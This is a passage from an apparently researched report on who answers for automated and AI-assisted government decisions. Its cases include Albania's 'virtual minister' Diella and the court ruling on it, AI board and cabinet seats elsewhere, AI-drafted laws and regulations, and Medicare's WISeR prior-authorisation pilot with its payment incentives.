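Thompson thinks that a careful inquiry can usually find people who were responsible for part of the harm. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine learns, there may be no such person. In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. A machine's operating instructions normally transfer control from the maker to the user. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

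Matthias's example of a learning machine is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay was not simply a defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve the blame.

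This argument does not apply to a fixed rule that relies on an old address, because a programmer wrote the rule and others can read it. It applies better to a statistical model, because perhaps nobody can explain why the model gave Ms Hart a score of 83. But if the model's settings stay the same after launch, the council can at least measure how often such scores are wrong. A system that keeps learning from new claims is most like the lift.

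Matthias does not think that statistics close the responsibility gap, because knowing how well most lifts perform does not rule out a particular error. But the council is responsible for using a system that it knew would wrongly refuse some tenants, even if it did not foresee Ms Hart's refusal. Matthias also argues that society cannot realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs that people can check cannot do the same work. That may be true of steering a vehicle on Mars, another of his examples, but it is much less convincing for housing benefit, which a caseworker can administer with a table of income limits.

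Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Kiener (2025) accepts that AI poses a serious problem about responsibility, but describes it as an abundance, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the debate repeats much older disputes about what responsibility is. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. It might be a relief, for instance, if no official had to choose which of two equally needy families got the only vacant flat. Ms Hart's case is different because the council got a fact wrong.

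Much of the disagreement comes from treating blame and accountability as the same thing. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together. But a tribunal can question the council and order it to pay Ms Hart without deciding that anyone deserves blame. So even if Matthias is right about blame, a government can still hold an institution accountable.

### Blaming the nearest human

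In practice, people often blame someone whether or not that person had control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not operate in self-driving mode. The driver may also have been looking at her phone. Elish argues that operators in such cases take more of the blame than their control warrants, without claiming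 that they are innocent.

The rules for approving a system can produce this result. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after such a handover, killing 228 people, the rules had no category for a failure in how the pilots and the automation worked together, which left only the pilots to blame. A council that calls its software "advisory" puts Mr Lowe in a similar position, because any wrong decision is then by definition his.

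People sometimes blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known. Her evidence, a handful of famous accidents and the American press coverage of them, shows how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often this happens in a benefits office.

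### Proposed remedies

Citron proposes "technological due process" to replace legal safeguards that can be lost when agencies automate decisions. American agencies must normally consult the public before making a rule, and must give people notice and a hearing before deciding their cases. When programmers alter a rule while coding it, they create a new rule, which the software then applies to individuals without public consultation, notice or a hearing.

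Citron would warn officials who hear appeals that people tend to follow a system's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong, a tendency called automation bias. She would also require them to state how far they had relied on the software. Her other proposal is to change how the *Mathews* test counts costs. If an expert would charge £30,000 to find the faulty address rule, no tribunal would order that for a single £900 claim. But if the rule has wrongly refused 400 tenants, correcting it is worth £360,000, and Citron thinks the test should count the benefit to all of them.

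Citron wants to replace public consultation by having vendors publish their source code and agencies test it. Independent experts would write hypothetical claims, with the correct result for each, and the agency would run them before launch and whenever the policy changed. One claim could come from a tenant whose adult son has moved out, though a payroll record still shows the old address. If the software refused the claim, the council would discover the fault before a real tenant lost money. Colorado piloted its system for only twenty days in a few counties before introducing it across the state.

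Publishing the code is most useful for fixed rules, because the code that fits a statistical model does not show what the model learned from the data. Testing works for both, but a vendor that knows the test cases can write software to pass them, so Citron wants the cases to keep changing. She also suggests review boards that would let the public comment on a system's design. She and Ryan Calo later argued in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency should adopt such tools only when they strengthen the foundations of its legitimacy.

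Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament or an audit office should review how agencies turn laws into code. For individuals, they suggest hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the programmed result in unusual cases, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess a person's situation on request. Staff could then consider evidence such as the landlord's letter, which the software may have no field for.

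A simpler remedy is to hold the agency liable for the error, whatever caused it. Ms Hart would only have to show that the refusal was wrong, not whether a programmer, a database or Mr Lowe was at fault. The council would pay her and then try to recover the money from the vendor. This puts the cost on the body that can test the software or stop using it. But the council pays with public money, and may find it cheaper to compensate the few people who appeal than to fix the fault. Thompson's named overseer would help, because one person would then have to explain why the errors continued.

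### Who could answer for Ms Hart's refusal

Suppose a developer wrote the twelve-month address rule, a vendor sold the software to the council, the software recommended refusal, and Mr Lowe signed without opening the file.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | What others can make them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the address rule worked, but nothing about Ms Hart | The code and its first tests | Correct the code, or give evidence to an inquiry |
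| Vendor | Its test results and any complaints from other councils | What it told the council, and how fast it fixed faults | Repair the software, pay damages or lose the contract, depending on its terms |
| Council | That its files held evidence the software might miss; it could have measured the error rate | Whether to buy, test or suspend the software, and how many files each caseworker handled | Explain the refusal to a tribunal, pay Ms Hart and recheck similar claims |
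| Mr Lowe | The recommendation; he would have known about the letter if he had opened the file | Whether to sign, with forty more files waiting | Explain himself to his manager, and perhaps face discipline |
| Minister | The national rules and any reports of widespread errors | The regulations, the funding and any conditions on using software | Answer to parliament, change the rules or resign |

Mr Lowe is partly at fault, since he could have read the letter in the file. But disciplining him would leave the address rule in place for the next tenant. The developer could change the rule but owes Ms Hart no explanation. The minister is too remote to have known about her claim, but can still be expected to answer for a fault that affects many councils.

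Of the five, only the council held Ms Hart's evidence, chose the software and can pay her. If the contract it signed lets the vendor keep the address rule secret, the council can give her the money but cannot tell her or the tribunal why the software recommended refusing her.

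## AI systems appointed to government posts

A few governments have appointed AI systems to posts that people normally hold. Albania has a "virtual minister" called Diella, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has given a system an advisory seat in its cabinet. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has put a system called SKAI on its board, and a Romanian prime minister took on one called Ion as an adviser. None of the four stood for election, unlike the AI candidates that have appeared in some elections. Diella's legal position is the clearest, because opposition deputies challenged it in Albania's Constitutional Court.

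### From chatbot to minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it to an assembly of his Socialist Party as the virtual minister in his next government. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* describes an avatar in traditional costume and a promise to eliminate corruption from public procurement. Procurement is how the state buys goods and services such as roads, medicines and computers, usually through a tender, in which firms submit competing bids. The idea is appealing because officials who run tenders may take bribes or favour relatives, and software has no personal motive to do either.

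President Bajram Begaj gave the post its legal basis in two decrees. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and Decree 333 of 15 September appointed his Council of Ministers, the Albanian cabinet. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the disputed wording makes the Prime Minister additionally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. On that wording, Diella received no power. The President's office gave a similar explanation at the time, quoted in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. It said Article 2 of the first decree assigned the Prime Minister a specific function, which the Socialists had proposed as winners of the May election.

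Many people understood the appointment as something grander. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees created a "virtual ministry", led by Diella, to oversee public procurement. Rama then presented Diella to parliament, which heard a speech in the avatar's voice. According to Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault*, the speech argued that the Constitution is about duty and transparency, not flesh and blood, and complained that people had hurt Diella's feelings by calling it unconstitutional.

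The speech did not make Diella accountable to parliament, because deputies cannot impose consequences on an avatar. They can impose them on Rama, who is responsible and can lose his office. If deputies argue with the avatar, they have less time to ask Rama how the system works and who controls it.

### What Diella has done in procurement

The Constitutional Court later described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which draws on the Albanian news agency ATSH. However, public evidence does not make clear which tenders Diella has worked on, if any, what it did in them, or whether officials followed its output.

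These details matter because corruption can enter a tender at several points. Suppose a town wants to resurface a road. Officials write the requirements, collect the bids, exclude any that are incomplete, score the rest, sign a contract and later inspect the work. A corrupt official might require every bidder to own an asphalt plant within ten kilometres, knowing that only one firm does. If Diella only checked bids against the requirements, it would correctly exclude all the other firms and the favoured one would win. Long after Diella's checks were over, an inspector could also take a bribe to approve thinner asphalt than the town had paid for.

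Diella could still help by flagging, for example, a firm that keeps winning by a narrow margin or a requirement that only one bidder meets. But someone has to decide what the software checks for and what happens after a warning. The decrees make the Prime Minister responsible for running it, and his government also awards contracts. If Diella had real power to exclude bidders, whoever controlled its settings could influence tenders across the whole state.

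To test the promise of clean tenders, the government would have to publish which tenders officials used Diella in, what step it carried out in each, and when they overruled it. Researchers could then compare the number of bidders and the prices in these tenders with those in similar tenders that did not use Diella. The comparison would be more convincing if some agencies had adopted the system earlier than others for reasons unrelated to corruption. Researchers would still need to interpret lower prices carefully, because a low bid may lead to poor work or extra charges after the contract begins.

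*Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?* (Dervishi, 2026) describes an event in August 2026 at which Rama asked Diella what it thought of its colleagues, just as the education minister, Mirela Kumbaro, appeared. Diella praised Kumbaro as a colleague with valuable experience in public service. The exchange shows that the government still presented Diella as a cabinet member almost a year after the decrees, but not that Diella was doing any procurement work.

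### The agency and the actor

Startmag also reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Prosecutors charged officials of the state agency that built Diella, but by August 2026 had not brought the indictments that would send the officials to trial. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development, so the charges are not evidence that anyone built or used it corruptly.

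An AI system that cannot take a bribe still depends on agency staff who may be corrupt, which bears on the argument that software is less corruptible than people. Those staff may choose the system's data, write its instructions and decide who can change them. An outside auditor could check their work, but would need access to the settings and a record of every change. A firm that lost a tender would need the same record to tell whether the rules had changed just before the deadline.

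The actor Anila Bisha sued over the government's use of her face and voice for Diella. Her lawsuit raises a different issue from the constitutional case, because a person can object to the use of her likeness for a minister whether or not the minister has any power. The lawsuit also bears on accountability, because Diella has no legal personality, meaning it cannot legally hold rights, own property or be a party to a case. Any remedy for Bisha therefore has to come from a person or an institution.

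### The challenge in the Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party brought the case against the decrees. According to JavaNews, they argued that the President had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the Prime Minister a responsibility found in neither the Constitution nor any law. They said this upset the separation of powers and bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers. They asked the Court to annul the sentences about Diella, but not the appointments of Rama and his human ministers.

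The Court considered the case on written documents in May 2026, rejected it by a majority on 8 October, and published its full reasons on 9 November. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the October announcement, in which the judges called the issue new and considered three possible grounds for hearing it, all from Article 131 of the Constitution, which lists the kinds of case the Court may decide.

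Letter "c" of that article lets the Court review *normative acts*, which lay down general rules. A decree requiring every ministry to consult an AI system before awarding a contract would be normative, because it would apply to many people and to future cases. The Court found that the sentences about Diella affected only the Prime Minister and did not by themselves create new powers or structures, so it could not review them under letter "c".

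The deputies' main complaint was that the decrees had created a new ministerial structure. The Court decided that it lacked jurisdiction partly because it thought they had not, so its ruling on jurisdiction also addressed the substance of the complaint. A judge who thought the decrees did create a ministry could also have found that the Court had jurisdiction, since a ministry affects everyone who deals with it.

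Letter "ç" covers *disputes over powers* between branches of government. The deputies argued that the President had interfered with the powers of the Prime Minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly. The Court accepted that such a dispute can exist even if the bodies involved deny it, because it depends on how an act affects another body's constitutional powers. This helped the deputies, since the President and the Prime Minister evidently agreed about Diella. But the Court held that the deputies could not bring this kind of claim. As a group of one fifth of the Assembly, they were not a party to the supposed conflict, and it had not directly harmed any of their own constitutional powers.

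The rule leaves a gap in practice, because those with the best legal claim had the least political reason to make it. Rama could have complained that the President had interfered with his powers, but the decree gave him a responsibility that his own party had proposed. The Council of Ministers was his cabinet. In the Assembly, a majority would have had to be willing to sue over a project of the Prime Minister it had just supported.

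The third ground, letter "e", allows the Court to review the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders, including ministers, and to decide whether any of them holds another role incompatible with the office. The Court found that Diella was not such an office-holder, whatever words the decrees used. According to the fuller explanation from November, quoted in Zëri, the virtual minister is a program with no physical existence, legal capacity or ability to act independently. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisational structure, property of its own or separate legal responsibility. The rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to it.

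That answer probably frustrated the deputies, who had objected that Diella became a minister without meeting the requirements for ministers. The Court replied that the requirements did not apply because Diella was not a minister. The government also lost something, because the title it can go on using gives Diella none of a minister's powers. Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, similarly reported for the public broadcaster that, under the decision, creating the platform is within the Prime Minister's powers, and the platform has no legal personality and exercises no public functions.

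Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. Zëri reports that they would have annulled the provisions as incompatible with the Constitution. They must therefore have thought the Court could review the decrees on at least one of the three grounds. The majority left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes, but did not uphold them after a full review.

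### The Court's statement about AI and public power

Before turning to jurisdiction, the Court stated the broader principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order for exercising public powers, responsibility and accountability. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. The Court derived this from the rule of law and from the principle of legality, under which a state body may act only within the powers the law gives it.

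Suppose a construction firm loses a tender and the agency explains that Diella excluded its bid. If the agency's officials made the exclusion their own decision, they have to give the legal reason for it. If they did not, nobody with the power to exclude the firm has done so. The agency cannot claim that Diella had the power and the officials only passed on its decision. This principle resembles the Danish rule against pleading that "the computer says no".

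The Court rejected the case for lack of jurisdiction, so its statement of the principle did not decide the outcome, and a later court might give it less weight for that reason. The principle concerns who holds power in law, so it does not stop officials from approving every ranking that Diella produces without reading the bids. That would be a de facto delegation, and the Court was not examining a tender where this might have happened.

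The Albanian decrees make one person, the Prime Minister, responsible for setting up and running Diella, so responsibility is clearer than for many ordinary automated systems. This is close to the named overseer that Thompson proposed, but the Prime Minister promoted the system and so has reasons not to look for its faults. Parliament can question him, but deputies would hardly know what to ask without a list of the tenders in which officials used Diella.

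### Similar posts in other countries

Outside Albania, most public information about these appointments comes from their sponsors' announcements. These announcements are good evidence of what a government intended, but not of what the system then did.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the UAE, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The UAE has separate programmes for drafting laws with AI and for running services with software agents, but the cabinet seat is only advisory. In law, ministers still make the decisions and answer for them. They answer mainly to the country's rulers, because the federal assembly is a consultative body that cannot dismiss them. The appointment therefore does little to reduce voters'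 influence over the cabinet, which was already small.

As with Mr Lowe's optional summary, the advice may still determine decisions if busy ministers read little else. An observer would need to see the system's analysis, the officials' own briefing and the decision to know how much influence the system had. Cabinets rarely publish such papers, whether people or AI systems write them.

Samruk-Kazyna, which holds Kazakhstan's stakes in companies such as the national railway, announced in October 2025 that SKAI had joined its board. According to press reports, SKAI has a vote. If so, it has more formal power than the other three systems, though over a state-owned company's business rather than decisions that legally bind the public. How much the vote matters depends on how the other directors vote. If eight human directors split evenly over a railway contract, for example, SKAI would decide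 the matter, but it could not change a six-to-two result.

A vote also raises a problem of accountability that advice does not. A director who votes for a reckless investment may have to explain it to the owner and may lose the seat. If SKAI cast the deciding vote for such an investment, the four directors who voted the same way could say that only half the human directors had supported it, and the four who voted against could say that they had opposed it. The government, as the fund's owner, could remove SKAI, but removal would not penalize it. The fund could avoid the problem by limiting SKAI to advice and requiring a majority of the human directors for every decision. To give SKAI a vote, the fund would also have to establish that a vote by software counts under the law governing its board.

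Nicolae Ciucă, then Romania's prime minister, introduced the AI system Ion in March 2023 as an honorary adviser that would collect what Romanians wrote online and report their views to the government. Ion had no power to make decisions, and Ciucă and his ministers were accountable for how they used its reports.

Diella's supporters promised better results, which is a claim about output legitimacy. Ion had more to do with input legitimacy, because the government presented it as a way for citizens to influence policy. But people who post about politics are not a representative sample of the public. If 5,000 angry drivers write about fuel prices and 50 patients write about a closed clinic, a faithful summary will make fuel prices look a hundred times more important than the clinic. Someone also has to decide whether to count repeated messages and how to treat organised campaigns. An elected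 deputy makes similar choices about which letters to take seriously, but voters can replace the deputy.

| System | Source of the post | Power | Who answers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | Two presidential decrees, September 2025 | None in law; a tool for processing procurement data | The Prime Minister, and officials for each tender | Public appearances and a court ruling, but no clear record of its work on tenders |
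| National AI System | Announcement by the UAE's prime minister, June 2025 | Advice to the cabinet | The ministers | Mainly the announcement |
| SKAI | Announcement by Samruk-Kazyna, October 2025 | A seat on the board, reportedly with a vote | The human directors and the government as owner | Mainly the announcement and press reports |
| Ion | Presentation by Romania's prime minister, March 2023 | Reports on what citizens write online | The prime minister and his cabinet | Mainly the presentation |

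### How far these cases count as evidence

The Albanian case shows that, under one country's law, a president can name an AI system in a decree, and a government can call it a minister, without delegating any public authority to it. It also shows that opponents may find it hard to get a ruling on such an appointment because the system has so little legal power. If the decree had let Diella exclude bidders on its own authority, the argument that the decree laid down no general rule would have been much weaker.

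These cases are poor evidence about whether AI makes good decisions for governments. If Diella has never chosen between two bids, the absence of scandals over its choices does not count in its favour, and a failure to reduce corruption would not prove that a more powerful system would also fail. Opinions of Diella are also poor evidence of whether people would accept losing a contract or a benefit because of a machine's decision. An Albanian who dislikes Diella may distrust AI, oppose Rama, or find the avatar silly, and one who likes it may be tired of corrupt officials.

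A title can still have effects of its own. Officials might find it easier to defend a dubious contract by saying that an incorruptible minister had checked the bids, even if the check covered only the paperwork. A losing firm might then see no point in appealing. Researchers could investigate whether this happens in Albania by interviewing bidders and comparing how often they appeal.

Official titles also don't reliably show where governments have delegated the most authority. Denmark's property valuation software has no cabinet post, but it completes most of its decisions without an official's involvement.

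## AI systems that draft laws and help decide cases

An AI system with no official title can still influence a binding decision if someone with legal power adopts a text or recommendation it produces. A chatbot wrote a city ordinance in Brazil, private companies use AI to review treatment requests for American Medicare patients, and software suggests sentences to some Malaysian judges. None of these outputs is binding until a person acts on it, but that person may know little about how the software produced it, or may not know that software was involved.

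### An ordinance written by ChatGPT

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the municipal water department from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that his 289-character instruction produced eight articles and a rationale. The draft broke off at a length limit. Rosário did not notice until the council's drafting office warned him, and he then went back to ChatGPT for help. The council passed the bill unanimously in October, the mayor approved it, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later, according to the South China Morning Post, Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

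Rosário chose to introduce the text, the council voted for it, and the mayor signed it, so everyone whose consent the law required had given it. But Rosário had deliberately not told the other councillors where the text came from. He said in an interview quoted by Fox News that if he had told them earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

Rosário defended himself by saying that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws already on the internet. The comparison is fair up to a point, since few people expect councillors to write every bill themselves. But ChatGPT also proposed excusing owners from paying their water bills until the department replaced the meter, which he had not asked for. He liked the idea and kept it. If he had copied it from another city, he could have asked officials there what it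 cost.

The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, accepted that no law prohibited any of this but called it a "dangerous precedent", because more complex laws might follow. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Rosário had chosen a dull subject because he expected the bill to pass easily. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that councillors would find a mistake in, say, a 200-page zoning code.

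### Regulations drafted with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the United States Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with a version of Google's language model Gemini. The report drew on the department's records and interviews with six of its staff. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, and thought Gemini would need no more than 20 minutes of that. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes.

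Under the plan, an official would give Gemini a topic, staff would correct Gemini's draft, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs would review it. The department would then normally publish the proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule. Only the final rule is binding, so officials would have several chances to change or reject what Gemini had written.

How much those chances help depends on how officials use them. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee understood that the staff's job would be to proofread. The sample document resembled a notice of a proposed rule but appeared to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter also dismissed most of the preamble to such documents as "word salad". But an agency must give its actual reasons in the preamble.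 If officials choose a rule and then have Gemini write the justification, they risk publishing reasons that no official actually had.

Agencies are also developing AI tools to sort public comments on proposed rules, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), and the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the rescission documents. An agency using both kinds of tool could have software write a proposal and then determine which objections officials read first.

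The 30-day timetable is a goal. One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was still unpublished, and the account doesn't show how good the draft was. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were available to check drafts. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern" write regulations. A more capable model would make fewer of the mistakes he fears, but a proofreader may still not realise that a draft already sets how much a railway should spend to prevent one derailment.

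### The UAE's plans for laws and services

The UAE government approved an AI-supported "regulatory intelligence ecosystem" in April 2025 to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*. Nine months later it was still developing the system. In a speech reported in UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, promised that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". She also said that the government had updated 90 per cent of federal legislation, which she described as the groundwork for the new system.

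Federal bodies send draft laws to a ministerial council, which reviews them and makes recommendations to the cabinet. In 2026 the government renamed the council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. It also supervises projects that expand the use of AI across the federal government, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The ministers who review a draft law therefore also oversee efforts to expand the use of the technology that may have helped write it.

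The plan for services goes further. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed announced that within two years half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He said such software can carry out a series of actions without human intervention. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the agents. The plan fits Al Hammadi's promise only if "human authority" means that a minister answers for what the agents do, not that a person considers each case.

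In May the cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The list covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The cabinet also approved training for 80,000 employees and told each ministry to form a team, headed by its minister, to set targets and measure progress. The government did not specify in either announcement which decisions an agent may make alone, or how someone could appeal against such a decision.

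Those details determine how much authority the UAE is delegating. An agent that renews a shop's licence when the paperwork is complete saves time, and its mistakes are easy to correct, but one that refuses a residence permit could force a family to leave the country. A ministry could count both towards the 50 per cent target. A minister who delayed the second agent to check its refusals would make slower progress on the measure the government uses to judge ministers. At the May meeting the cabinet also ordered a law on AI in health care that will cover legal liability and patients' rights, but it announced no equivalent for permits or licences. It also gave no figures for errors or appeals, so the plan is not yet evidence that agents run services well or badly.

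### Medicare's review of treatment requests

Much more information is available about an American programme, partly because campaigners sued for its records. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. On 1 January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, private companies now use AI to help review 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say approving treatment in advance can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous".

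Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the company a request with the patient's medical records. The company uses software and clinical staff to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, and should normally answer within three days. Before the company refuses a request, a clinician must review it and confirm that it does not meet the rules. A doctor can treat the patient without sending a request first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

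The company's clinician is the last person who must consider the medical merits before a refusal. The legally binding step comes later, when a separate contractor pays or denies the doctor's claim. That contractor acts on the company's decision, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies, as quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS has thus openly delegated authority to a company. If the company's clinicians approve whatever refusals the software recommends, they are delegating that authority de facto to the software.

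A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. A formal appeal is harder to obtain because only denied claims can be appealed, so the doctor would first have to give the treatment, bill Medicare and wait for the denial. A clinic might risk not being paid for an injection, but it is less likely to take that risk for neck surgery. Any appeal figures CMS publishes will therefore leave out patients who gave up on the treatment after a refusal.

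### How the companies earn money

CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when the company refuses a request. It starts with the average amount Medicare pays for the treatment in that area. It then reduces that amount by the percentage of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that companies are not paid for savings Medicare was already making. The company receives 25 per cent of the remainder, adjusted for the accuracy and speed of its work.

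Suppose that Medicare pays an average of $2,000 for an injection and denied 10 per cent of such claims in 2025. Deducting 10 per cent leaves $1,800. The company's share for a denial is a quarter of that, or $450, and it earns nothing for an approval. It receives the full $450 if its quality score is high, 95 per cent if the score is middling, and 90 per cent, or $405, if the score is in the lowest band.

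CMS argues in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the scheme discourages improper refusals. CMS pays the company only once for each patient and treatment, and the company bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS takes the money back if an appeal succeeds, and it can audit companies, withhold their pay or remove them from the pilot.

These rules work well against mistakes that a doctor contests. Suppose a company makes 400 correct refusals and 100 wrong ones, each worth $450 to it, and doctors get 70 of the wrong ones reversed. The company still earns $13,500 from the other 30. The quality score could deter this because it affects pay for every refusal, including the correct ones. Falling to the lowest score would cost the company $19,350, more than it gained from its mistakes, but falling to the middle score would cost only $9,675 and leave it better off than if it had made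 no mistakes. So the deterrent depends heavily on how many wrong refusals the audits find.

Under the exemption rule, doctors who have made at least ten requests and had at least 90 per cent approved can stop asking for permission. This spares reliable doctors some paperwork, but it also creates a second incentive, because the company can no longer earn anything by refusing their requests.

### Refusals and delays in the pilot

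The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September 2026. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the companies, Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software was not ready, and planned to approve every request automatically until it was.

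Hanson describes a later release containing letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters, and in Washington, CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials. The New Jersey company took "full responsibility" for its backlog. The Arizona company blamed technical problems, which it said had not affected its clinical reviews.

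Delays can do harm even when the company eventually approves the treatment. A report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Under the pilot, he was refused an injection on 4 March, then approved for it on 30 March after his doctor contested the refusal. He can now walk again. The report also cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that once took about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Neither source is neutral, since Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals earn money from these procedures, but CMS's own letters confirm serious delays.

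The figure of 20,000 refusals does not show how many patients wrongly lost treatment. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. Companies may also refuse requests because of paperwork errors. In June 2026 members of Congress were still asking CMS how many requests the companies had approved, refused and dismissed, and how often people appealed, according to a letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). Even with those figures, independent clinicians would need to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, to estimate how many were wrong.

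It is also unclear how much of the trouble comes from AI. Unsent letters and broken websites are ordinary administrative failures, and a company that employed only human reviewers would have the same financial reason to refuse. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' AI systems. CMS would have to publish how often clinicians reject refusals the software recommends, and how long they spend on each file, before anyone could judge whether their review is an effective safeguard. Trials with other officials suggest why this could matter, but the figures for WISeR can't be inferred from them.

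Evidence for the promised savings is also indirect. In the notice that created the pilot (Federal Register, 2025), CMS cites earlier programmes in which requiring permission in advance reduced spending on the treatments concerned. Those programmes support requiring advance permission but do not show that AI improves it. Spending would also fall if patients went without treatment they needed.

GAO found in May 2026 that the notice was a rule, which the government should have submitted to Congress before it took effect so that Congress could object. By then, patients had been subject to the pilot for four months. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. Congress can still end the pilot, and the temporary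 spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Sentencing recommendations in Malaysia

In Malaysia, the software's advice goes to a judge, who can depart from it and sees the defendant in court. Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using a sentencing tool in February 2020. It covered drug possession and rape at first, and drew on cases from 2014 to 2019. SoyaCincau (2020) reported the judiciary's assurance that the tool would "lead to consistency of sentencing".

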